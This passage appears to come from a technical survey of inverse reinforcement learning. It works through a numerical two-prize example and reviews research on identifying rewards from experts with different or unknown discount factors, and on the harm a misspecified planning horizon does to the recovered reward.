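Not every change in the environment is informative. If the way from B to L were closed, an observer who knows γ would learn nothing about the reward from the new behaviour, because every reward that fits the old behaviour already predicts it, as van der Laan and colleagues proved.

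Rolland and colleagues checked their rank condition in simulations. In 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. They also used a grid of 100 squares on which a move sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. On this grid, the behaviour of two experts determined the reward up to a constant if they had different discount factors, or if they had the same discount factor but random moves were twice as common for one as for the other.

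In many realistic problems, part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. A farmer may hate rain, but adding a penalty for rainy days to the farmer's reward changes none of the farmer's decisions, whatever the discount factor. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous and prove that when the state includes one, no number of experts is enough to fully determine the reward, even if the variable behaves differently for each expert.

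### Predicting without identifying the reward

An observer who wants only to predict behaviour may not need to know how much the farmer hates rain. Rolland and colleagues found that all rewards that fit two experts predict the same behaviour in a third environment if and only if seeing an expert there would give the observer no further information about the reward.

In the two-prize example, an observer who sees the experts with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 can predict that an expert with γ = 0.5 chooses B 58.7% of the time, but can't predict the effect of diverting the road. The reward that gives 4 for S, 3 for B and 3 for L fits both experts, but under it the γ = 0.9 agent would take the diverted road 2.7% of the time instead of 28.9%.

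In one of the simulations, wind pushed the agent an extra step across the grid. The reward was not identifiable because the wind is exogenous. But after seeing four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, the observer could train an agent to behave optimally under a new distribution. Seeing more experts brought no further improvement. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

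The same pattern appeared in a standard model of business investment, where a firm chooses how much to invest given its capital and a productivity level it can't control. With 400 states, identifying the reward from two firms would require a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. The two firms' choices were still enough to predict what a third firm would do if its productivity were far more volatile.

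Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (the firm's output, remaining capital and investment) made the reward identifiable. It also removed the usual free constant, because no combination of those features is constant across states. The restriction came from knowing how the simulated firms earned money, so the result doesn't show that an observer could find the right features for a real firm.

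### When the observer has to estimate the policies

The theorems assume that the observer knows both policies exactly. With real data the observer has only estimates, and small errors in them can matter a great deal. Suppose the observer sees each expert make 1,000 choices at B and estimates x, the difference in reward between L and T, whose true value is 3. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.3, the standard error is about 0.25. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, it is about 1.7, even though both pairs of experts meet the same rank condition. The error is larger because the second pair behave so similarly that the observer has to divide a small, noisy difference between their log-odds by 0.1, the difference between their discount factors.

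Cao and colleagues describe this problem in terms of conditioning. A linear system's singular values measure how much the data respond to changes in the unknowns in different directions. The smallest is always zero here, because of the constant. If the second smallest is also close to zero, some other change to the values has almost no effect on the experts' choices, and the observer can't estimate it reliably. The rank only shows whether the second smallest is exactly zero, so Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest.

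A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can also make a system that lacks full rank appear to have it. Rolland and colleagues show that when each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true system has the required rank if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. Halving ε takes about four times as many observations.

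### Several horizons in one demonstration

A single expert with a deadline can provide decisions at different horizons, because its last decision is myopic and it looks one step further ahead in each earlier one. If the reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches, the observer can compare these decisions much as if they came from experts with different discount factors.

Suppose the agent in the two-prize example can also wait in A, makes three decisions, and gets nothing after the third. The observer watches many runs and knows γ.

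1. Choices at the last decision show exactly how much more the agent likes one action than another in each state.
2. At the second-to-last decision, the observer subtracts those preferences. What remains at A shows how A, S and B compare in value with one decision left, and what remains at B does the same for L and T.
3. At the first decision, moving to S leads to T, whereas waiting keeps the agent in A. Comparing these two choices connects the value of T to the value of A, so the observer can now compare all five states.

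The agent's behaviour therefore determines every reward up to a constant. If the agent could not wait in A, the third step would fail and the reward would remain ambiguous.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives general conditions for identifying the reward when each action has a certain outcome and there is a single starting state. As in the path model of Ziebart and colleagues, the probability of each path determines its total reward up to a constant. These totals are enough to recover the reward of each step if the possible paths are varied enough.

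Their condition requires some number of steps, T₀, after which the agent could be taking any action in any state. A horizon of at least 2T₀ is then long enough to determine the reward up to a constant. If the agent can also get from any state-action pair to any other, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and it holds exactly when the lengths of the possible round trips have no common factor greater than one.

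A common factor causes trouble because it makes the agent's position depend partly on how many steps it has taken. If every route alternates between two groups of rooms, the number of steps determines which group the agent is in, so a bonus for being in one group changes none of its choices. A single place where the agent can stand still breaks this pattern. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to include a place where the mouse can stay still.

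When outcomes are random, the agent may have too little control to reveal its preferences. Kim and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that lands in a random state whatever it does. Even if one state has a much larger reward than the others, the agent chooses its actions at random, so a constant reward explains its behavior just as well.

Theorem 4 of Cao and colleagues extends the finite-horizon result to random outcomes and to any known reward at the deadline. Its first condition, full access, requires that the agent could be in any state when it makes its last decision. Its second condition, full action-rank, concerns the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state. Each sequence of actions produces a list of these times, one for each state, and there must be as many linearly independent lists as there are states. When full access holds, the policy determines an unchanging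 reward up to a constant if and only if full action-rank also holds.

Cao and colleagues also give simpler sufficient conditions. If outcomes are certain and the agent can both wait in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, then d + 1 decisions are enough. In the two-prize example d is 2, which gives the three decisions used above. The same bound holds for random outcomes if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states.

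These results still require a known discount factor and an agent that knows when the deadline is. They also require a lot of data, because the observer has to estimate a separate policy for each number of remaining decisions and can't pool the decisions from one long run.

### When the discount factors are unknown

Researchers rarely know anyone's discount factor, so it matters whether the experts' behaviour can reveal that as well. In the two-prize example it can, if the reward depends only on the state. Let x again be the reward in L minus the reward in T, and let y be the reward in S minus the reward in B. The four log-odds give four equations:

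2.7 = γ₁x

0.9 = γ₂x

1.589 = γ₁(2.765 − y)

0.072 = γ₂(1.241 − y)

The figures 2.765 and 1.241 also come from the experts' choices. Each is the negative logarithm of that expert's probability of going straight from B to T, and it measures how much the option of going to L adds to the value of B.

The first two equations show that γ₁ is three times γ₂. With unrounded log-odds, dividing the third equation by the fourth and using this ratio gives (2.765 − y) ÷ (1.241 − y) = 7.32, so y = 1. The third equation then gives γ₁ = 0.9, so γ₂ = 0.3 and x = 3. The observer has recovered both discount factors and both differences in reward.

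This success depends on very accurate data. The γ = 0.3 expert would choose B in about 518 of 1,000 runs. If the count were 534 by chance, and the other three log-odds were exactly right, the equations would give discount factors of 0.77 and 0.26. If it were 502, γ₁ would be 1.03, which is impossible. Both counts are only about one standard error from 518.

The calculation also can't test whether the reward is state-only, because it uses every equation to solve for the unknowns. If both experts got an extra 0.3 from the step to L itself, the observer would still find a perfect fit, but with discount factors of 0.94 and 0.38. A third expert would add two log-odds and only one unknown, leaving one equation to test the model.

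Even the timing of the reward can decide whether there is a solution. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied experts with a shared state-only reward and unknown discount factors, but in their model the agent collects a state's reward on arrival, without discounting the first one. With this convention, both experts in the two-prize example would have log-odds of 3 at B, so the choice at B would no longer reveal the ratio of their discount factors. The choices at A would give

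1.744 = 3.049γ₁ − y

−0.085 = 3.049γ₂ − y

These equations only show that the discount factors differ by 0.6. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 with y = 1 fit perfectly, and so do 0.6 and 0 with y = 0.085. More experts wouldn't help, because each would add one equation and one unknown.

Yao and colleagues developed two algorithms for this problem. The first extends one of Ng and Russell's original methods and is for experts who always take the best action. If it only added up the margins by which the experts' actions beat the alternatives, it could assign the same discount factor to experts who behave differently. So it first finds the states and actions where the experts' choices can be strictly better, then maximizes the smallest of those margins, with a penalty on large rewards.

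The second algorithm extends maximum causal entropy IRL to several entropy-regularised experts. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations usually solves that problem when the discount factor is known. Yao and colleagues prove that this can fail when the discount factors are unknown, because the most likely solution may not reproduce the experts' policies. Both of their algorithms therefore search over sets of discount factors and find the best reward for each set. They use Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new set based on earlier results. For three experts, this took about 100 attempts or fewer in their simplest problem, compared with a million on a fine grid.

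Yao and colleagues then examined how many sets of discount factors could reproduce the experts' policies, trying every combination in steps of 0.01 in three small simulated problems. With three experts, only the true discount factors worked. But two experts were not enough in the simplest problem, a "toy domain" where experts trade the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. For every pair of discount factors tried there, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards had a generalisation error above 0.5 on new tasks, which Yao and colleagues count as generalising poorly.

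An observer who assumed the wrong pair would therefore have found a unique reward and a perfect fit, with no sign of the error, so a unique solution is reassuring only if the assumptions behind it are right. The result for three experts is more encouraging, but it comes from exact policies in problems the researchers designed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their second algorithm accepts more solutions in practice, because it matches the experts' behaviour only within a tolerance.

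With three experts in the toy domain, the first algorithm estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These were not the true values, but they were in the right order, as were the estimates in the other two problems. The algorithms may therefore show which experts are more patient, but not how patient each one is. The learned rewards mostly transferred well, with average errors of 0.04 or less in five of the six combinations of algorithm and problem.

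### Changing the future but not the present

Economists have another way to learn a discount factor, using only one agent. They look for something that changes what the agent can expect later but not its current rewards. The assumption that current rewards stay the same is called an exclusion restriction.

For an agent at A, closing the way from B to L doesn't affect the steps to B and S, but it makes B less valuable. The log-odds of choosing B fall from 1.589 to −0.9, a drop of 2.489. Before the closure, the option of going to L added 2.765 to the value of B, which the observer knows from how rarely the agent went straight from B to T. The drop must equal γ times this loss, so γ = 2.489 ÷ 2.765 = 0.9. The observer can therefore learn the discount factor from this closure without knowing any rewards, although the closure didn't help in learning the reward when γ was known.

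Abbring and Daljord (2020) analysed exclusion restrictions for dynamic discrete choice models. Under such a restriction, the observer knows that two current rewards are equal, for example the rewards of the same action in two states, although different futures follow. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the discounted future, which gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. They showed that this equation narrows the discount factor to a finite number of values, possibly more than one.

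Two discount factors can fit the same choice. Suppose an action brings a reward of 4 at the next step and a loss of 5 at the step after that. Its value is 4γ − 5γ², which is 0.6 when γ = 0.2 and also when γ = 0.6. The more patient agent gives more weight to both the gain and the loss, and these differences cancel out. An observer who knew every reward would still need to see another choice to tell the two agents apart.

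The agent also has to know that its prospects have changed. If nobody told the agent at A about the closure, it would still choose B 83.0% of the time, and the calculation would give γ = 0. The observer would conclude that the agent was completely myopic, when it was planning ahead using outdated information.

### Whether such people exist

Researchers can give several simulated agents the same reward and different discount factors, but it is much harder to find two people who differ only in their horizon. Yao and colleagues suggest studying intensive-care teams that take patients off ventilators more or less quickly, and users of health apps who choose goals for the next year or for several years ahead. But a team that acts quickly may be more worried about the harms of ventilation, and someone who picks a one-year goal may want something different from someone who picks a three-year goal.

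In the two-prize example, suppose the second expert is as patient as the first, with γ = 0.9, but values the small prize at 1.16 and the large one at 1. This expert chooses B 51.8% of the time and L 71.1% of the time, exactly like the expert with γ = 0.3 and the original reward. An observer who assumed that the two experts shared a reward would find that all four equations held exactly, and would wrongly conclude that the second expert was impatient rather than less interested in the large prize.

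Observing the same person in different circumstances seems more promising. Rolland and colleagues suggest this for economics and finance, where conditions change constantly. For example, a commuter faces road closures, a shopper learns of a future price rise, or an employee nears the end of a contract. The observer must assume that the person's tastes stay the same and that the person understands the change, which is often easier to believe than that two people want exactly the same things. An experimenter can make these assumptions more believable by choosing at random when to close a road and telling everyone in advance.

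## What a wrong horizon does to the recovered reward

Observers usually have to assume a discount factor because they can't measure it directly. Suppose an observer knows the exact choice percentages of the γ = 0.9 agent in the two-prize example but assumes γ = 0.5. The observer also knows that A, B and T carry no reward, so only the rewards in S and L are unknown.

At B, the log-odds of choosing L over T are 2.7. The observer takes this to be 0.5 times the reward in L, and infers that L is worth 5.4 instead of 3. The observer still gets 2.765 for the value of B, because that value follows from the probability that the agent goes straight from B to T. At A, the log-odds of choosing B over S are 1.589, which the observer takes to be 0.5 times the difference in value between B and S. The observer therefore infers that the difference is 3.177 and that S is worth 2.765 − 3.177 = −0.41.

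An agent with these rewards and γ = 0.5 chooses B 83.0% of the time and L 93.7% of the time, exactly like the real agent. But the observer overestimates the large prize and assigns the small one a negative reward, because an impatient agent would need a strong reason to pass up a prize one step away.

The mistake matters if someone diverts the road from A to B so that it leads to T, which leaves the agent to choose between S and T. The real agent goes to S 71.1% of the time. The table shows what observers with different assumptions would predict, each using the inferred reward with the same γ that produced it:

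| Assumed γ | Inferred reward in S | Inferred reward in L | Predicted chance of S after the diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 2.73 | 75.9% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 71.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 3.38 | 65.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.41 | 5.4 | 44.9% |
| 0.3 | −2.53 | 9 | 31.9% |

Every row fits the original choices perfectly, so checking the fit won't reveal a wrong γ. Small errors in γ do little harm here, but once the assumed γ falls below about 0.57, the recovered reward for the small prize becomes negative.

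Correcting γ afterwards doesn't help unless the observer also refits the reward, because the errors in the two offset each other. With the rewards from the γ = 0.5 row, a planner with the true γ of 0.9 would choose B 99.1% of the time in the original environment.

Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, give an example in which the observer overestimates the agent's patience. From state 1, their agent can go straight to state 4 or take a longer route through states 2 and 3 to state 5. With γ = 0.35, it goes to state 4. They then applied maximum-entropy IRL to this behaviour with an assumed γ of 0.9:

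| State | True reward | Learnt reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 |

The reward for state 4, which the agent chose, became slightly negative, and the large negative reward for state 2 disappeared. A planner using the learnt reward with γ = 0.9 takes the long route, so it doesn't even reproduce the agent's behaviour.

But the wrong discount factor can't be the whole explanation. With the true rewards, an agent with γ = 0.9 would also go to state 4, since the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one only 0.9 × (−8) + 0.9³ × 10 = 0.09. So there was a reward that explained the agent's choice at γ = 0.9, but the algorithm did not find it. The two-prize example is better evidence about the discount factor, because the harm remains even when the fit is perfect.

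Giwa and Lee address this by estimating the discount factor γ along with the reward. They model a path's probability as proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward, then adjust both γ and the reward weights to make the demonstrations more likely. In their simulated grids, the estimates of γ were generally within 0.03 of the true value. But they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features, and acknowledge that different combinations of reward and discount factor can make the same data equally likely. They found rewards that were zero in most states easier to recover.

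### No guarantee, however small the error

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes in the behavioural model an observer can make and still infer a good enough reward. They assumed unlimited data, and counted a reward as good enough if it had the same optimal policies as the true one in a given environment. Any error in the discount factor fails this test if the behavioural model is unaffected by potential shaping and actions affect where the agent goes. The result covers both optimal and entropy-regularised agents.

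The proof works because shaping is harmless at only one discount factor. Suppose someone wants to use the inferred reward with a discount factor γ₃. The agent's γ and the observer's assumed γ are different, so at least one of them differs from γ₃.

- If the observer's assumed γ differs from γ₃, rewards that look equivalent to the observer can have different optimal policies at γ₃.
- If the agent's γ differs from γ₃, two agents can behave identically although their rewards have different optimal policies at γ₃. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, and no single inferred reward can be right for both agents.

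A wrong weight on randomness, by contrast, does not change how the recovered reward ranks policies. An observer who assumed a weight of 2 in the two-prize example, with the right γ, would infer prizes of 2 and 6, which only doubles all the rewards.

Skalse and Abate acknowledged that their test is strict because it requires exactly the same optimal policies. They thought the inferred reward would presumably order policies similarly if the assumed γ was nearly right, but their next paper shows that this isn't guaranteed.

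*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart two rewards are. For each reward, it takes the version with the smallest sum of squares that shaping can produce and scales it to length 1. The score is half the distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards order all policies in the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, no score below 0.5 can be guaranteed between the recovered reward and the true reward.

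The two-prize example shows how a tiny error in γ can do so much damage. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.89 and lets actions carry rewards. One reward that fits adds 890 for the step from A to B and subtracts 1,000 for either move out of B. At γ = 0.89 the bonus and the penalty cancel exactly. At γ = 0.9 the penalty is 900 when discounted back to A, so going to B is worth 10 less than it should be, and an agent with this reward would choose B only 0.02% of the time. Counting each of the seven moves once, the score for this reward at γ = 0.9 is 0.58. If only S and L can carry rewards, the score is below 0.01 for an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 and 0.20 for one who assumes γ = 0.5.

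The theorem describes the worst case among all possible rewards, not the error an observer should expect. Few people would find a reward of 890 followed by one of −1,000 plausible, and an algorithm that penalised large rewards would avoid it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid the problem if the true reward satisfies the restriction. In the extreme case where the observer knows that only one transition carries a reward, a wrong γ may do no harm, because γ no longer affects which policies are best.

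Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate point out, so some error in γ is likely. How much damage this does depends on what else the observer knows about the reward, so in practice, improving the estimate of γ doesn't seem to be enough.

### Recordings that end before the plan pays off

An observer can also misjudge the horizon because the data cover too short a period. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) describe this problem in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some plans involve a long series of unpleasant actions to reach a distant goal, such as studying every night to do well in a test. If the data end before the test, an observer may conclude that the student enjoys studying for its own sake.

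Suppose that recordings of the γ = 0.9 agent in the two-prize example stop as soon as it reaches S or B. The observer knows that S is worth 1 and treats the end of the recording as the end of the problem. The observer can then explain the preference for B only by assigning a reward to B itself. The log-odds of 1.589 must equal 0.9 times the difference between the two rewards, so B must be worth 2.765.

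The reward the observer infers for B is exactly B's true value, but B has no reward of its own and is worth visiting only because it leads to L. If someone closed the path from B to L, the observer would still predict that the agent chooses B 83.0% of the time, but the agent would actually choose it 28.9% of the time.

More recordings of the same length would only make the observer more confident in the mistake. Longer recordings would help, but Steinhardt and Evans expect short snapshots of many people to be much easier to obtain than a continuous record of one person. Online services, for example, log what users do during a visit but rarely have a record of why they came.

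### When a shorter horizon helps

With limited data, small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the recovered reward. An agent with prizes of 0.001 and 0.003 behaves almost exactly like one with penalties of the same size, because both choose nearly at random. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can rule out this kind of confusion.

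Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner with few demonstrations should sometimes use a lower discount factor than the expert's. In their setup, the expert always takes the best action for the true reward and a discount factor γ₀. The learner sees N of the expert's choices, picks a discount factor γ̂ no higher than γ₀, infers a reward, and plans with that reward and γ̂. The loss is how much worse the learner's policy does than the expert's in the state where the gap is widest, measured with the true reward and γ₀.

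They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most the sum of two terms:

estimation term = 2R ÷ (1 − γ̂)² × √(log(|S| × |Π| ÷ δ) ÷ 2N)

horizon term = R × (γ₀ − γ̂) ÷ ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

Here R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The estimation term reflects errors in the inferred reward. It grows with γ̂, partly because, in this analysis, a longer horizon allows more policies and so makes it easier to overfit a few demonstrations. The horizon term is the loss from planning with too low a discount factor, and it falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. With little data, the sum can be smallest at some γ̂ below γ₀. As N grows, the estimation term shrinks and the best γ̂ moves towards γ₀.

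The idea is familiar from statistics, where a simpler model often predicts better when data are scarce. The mathematical case for it here is weaker than it looks, for three reasons:

- The bound is very loose. With γ₀ = 0.99, 100 states, 100 demonstrated choices and δ = 0.05, it never falls below 99% of the largest possible loss, even if |Π| is only 1.
- The proof has a gap. The derivation in the appendix gives an estimation term that grows with the square root of N, whereas the stated bound has one that shrinks.
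- The count of policies depends on an unstated restriction. Xu and colleagues say that |Π| is 1 at γ = 0, but any policy is optimal for a myopic agent whose reward favours that policy's actions. Their count holds only if the best immediate action in each state is fixed in advance.

The set of policies that state-only rewards can make optimal is the same at every γ above 0, provided the size of the rewards isn't limited. For any policy in this set, one can choose state values that favour it, then get the reward by subtracting γ times the expected value of the next state from each state's value. A larger set of policies therefore can't be the whole reason long horizons overfit.

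Part of the reason may be that errors in the learned reward affect the values of more distant states when γ̂ is high. If the learner misjudges the reward of a state ten steps away by 1, the value of the current state changes by 0.90 at γ̂ = 0.99 but by only 0.03 at γ̂ = 0.7. A short horizon keeps bad estimates in one part of the environment from spoiling decisions elsewhere, but it also keeps good estimates from improving those decisions, so the shortest horizon isn't always the best.

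### Choosing the horizon by cross-validation

The experiments are the stronger part of the case. Xu and colleagues adapted two algorithms: the linear-programming method of Ng and Russell and the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. For the linear-programming method, they chose the discount factor by cross-validation:

1. Divide the expert's choices at random into a training set with 80% of them and a validation set with the rest.
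2. Draw 20 candidate discount factors between 0 and γ₀.
3. For each candidate, infer a reward from the training set and compute the best policy for that reward and discount factor.
4. Keep the candidate whose policy disagrees with the expert in the fewest validation states.

The maximum-entropy method has no discounting, so they varied the number of steps it looked ahead instead.

The experiments tested both algorithms on four kinds of simulated grid, with ten random environments of each kind. The true horizon was γ₀ = 0.99 for the linear-programming method and 20 steps for the maximum-entropy method.

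| Task | Grid | Where the rewards are |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 4 goal squares |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 6 goal squares |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | On coloured objects, with an amount set by the outer colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | Positive or negative, depending on which colours are nearby |

Both algorithms copied the expert best with a horizon shorter than the true one, on all four tasks and with every amount of data tested. When data were limited, the number of wrong actions typically fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply. Horizons picked by cross-validation led to almost as few wrong actions as those picked with access to the expert's actions in every state, and clearly fewer than the true horizon.

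The best horizon was long when the learner had seen very few choices, dropped sharply as the data increased, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner with almost no data needs a long horizon to extend what it has seen to nearby states, and that overfitting becomes the main problem only once it has a moderate amount.

With plenty of data, the linear-programming method did well even at very low discount factors. It could match the expert's action in each state separately, so a longer horizon helped little. The maximum-entropy method could not match each state separately because its reward had to be a weighted sum of state features.

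The maximum-entropy tests may exaggerate the benefit of short horizons. Xu and colleagues generated new demonstrations for each horizon and kept the total number of demonstrated states the same. With 100 states, that meant five runs at a horizon of 20 but 20 runs at a horizon of 5, each from a random starting point. The shorter horizons may have done better partly because the demonstrations covered more of the grid. An observer with a fixed set of recordings would not get this advantage.

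The tests also provide little evidence about whether the inferred rewards were right. Xu and colleagues counted the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's, in the environment where the expert had acted. They did not test the learner in a new environment, and a harmless difference in action counted the same as a harmful one.

### Planning a few steps at a time

Other researchers have shortened the horizon to save computation. A receding-horizon planner looks only a few steps ahead, takes one action, and then plans again from the new state. MacGlashan and Littman (2015) built an IRL method around such a planner in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*. The method copies actions when it has no lookahead, and moves towards inferring a goal and planning for it as the horizon grows. They found that planning with a short horizon took much less computation and still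 generalised better than direct imitation.

A short-horizon planner can imitate a far-sighted agent because its reward can make up for the steps it doesn't consider. In the two-prize example, a planner that looks one step ahead copies the γ = 0.9 agent if the rewards are 1 in S, 2.765 in B, 3 in L and 0 in T. The observer with truncated recordings inferred the same figure of 2.765. Putting the value of B into its reward is a useful shortcut for someone who wants a planner that needs little compute in this environment, but it is an error for someone who wants to know what the agent cares about.

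*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) also uses a horizon, but in a different sense. Its algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, models drivers as choosing with some randomness over the first few road segments, which is realistic but takes a lot of computation. The horizon is the number of these segments. For the rest of the trip, the algorithm uses a faster planner that always takes the best route.

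Even with a short horizon, the model therefore assumes that drivers plan all the way to their destination. The horizon determines where the model stops allowing for randomness, and so how much computation it needs. An unlimited horizon gives a version of maximum-entropy IRL, and a horizon of one gives the action-based model that Ziebart and colleagues compared with their own.

The 16 to 24% improvement in route quality is a result for the whole system, so we can't credit it to the horizon alone. It also doesn't show that assuming a lower discount factor than the drivers' would improve the recovered reward.

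### Limited data and new environments

Skalse and Abate's warnings are compatible with Xu and colleagues' advice because they concern different situations. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and judge the reward itself, whereas Xu and colleagues assume limited data and judge a policy computed with the same discount factor that they used to infer the reward. An error in the reward can then offset an error in the discount factor, as it did when the observer with γ = 0.5 reproduced the two-prize agent's behavior perfectly.

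Assuming the wrong horizon can bias predictions for a new environment, such as the one with the diverted road. Suppose the observer has recorded 100 runs from A and again lets only S and L carry rewards. The true log-odds of choosing S over T after the diversion are 0.9. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 estimates this with a standard error of about 0.46. Assuming γ = 0.5 reduces the standard error to about 0.34, because the estimate gives less weight to the value of B, which the observer must infer from the few runs in which the agent goes straight from B to T. But the estimates then centre on −0.21, which is 1.1 too low, and more data would not remove this error.

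A modest reduction in γ could still be worthwhile in a new environment if data were scarce enough for the gain in precision to outweigh the bias. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and the result would depend on how the new environment differed from the old one.

The horizon that cross-validation selects is also a poor measure of the expert's patience (γ). In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the selected horizon shortened and then lengthened as the amount of data grew, although the expert's horizon stayed the same.

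Held-out choices from the same environment cannot reveal the problem either. In the two-prize example, every assumed γ from 0.3 to 0.99 predicts the held-out choices at A and B equally well. But an observer who held out some runs with the diverted road would see the agent go to S about 71% of the time and could reject γ = 0.5, which predicts 45%. An observer who wants to predict behavior in new environments should therefore include in the validation data at least one environment that they did not use to infer the reward.
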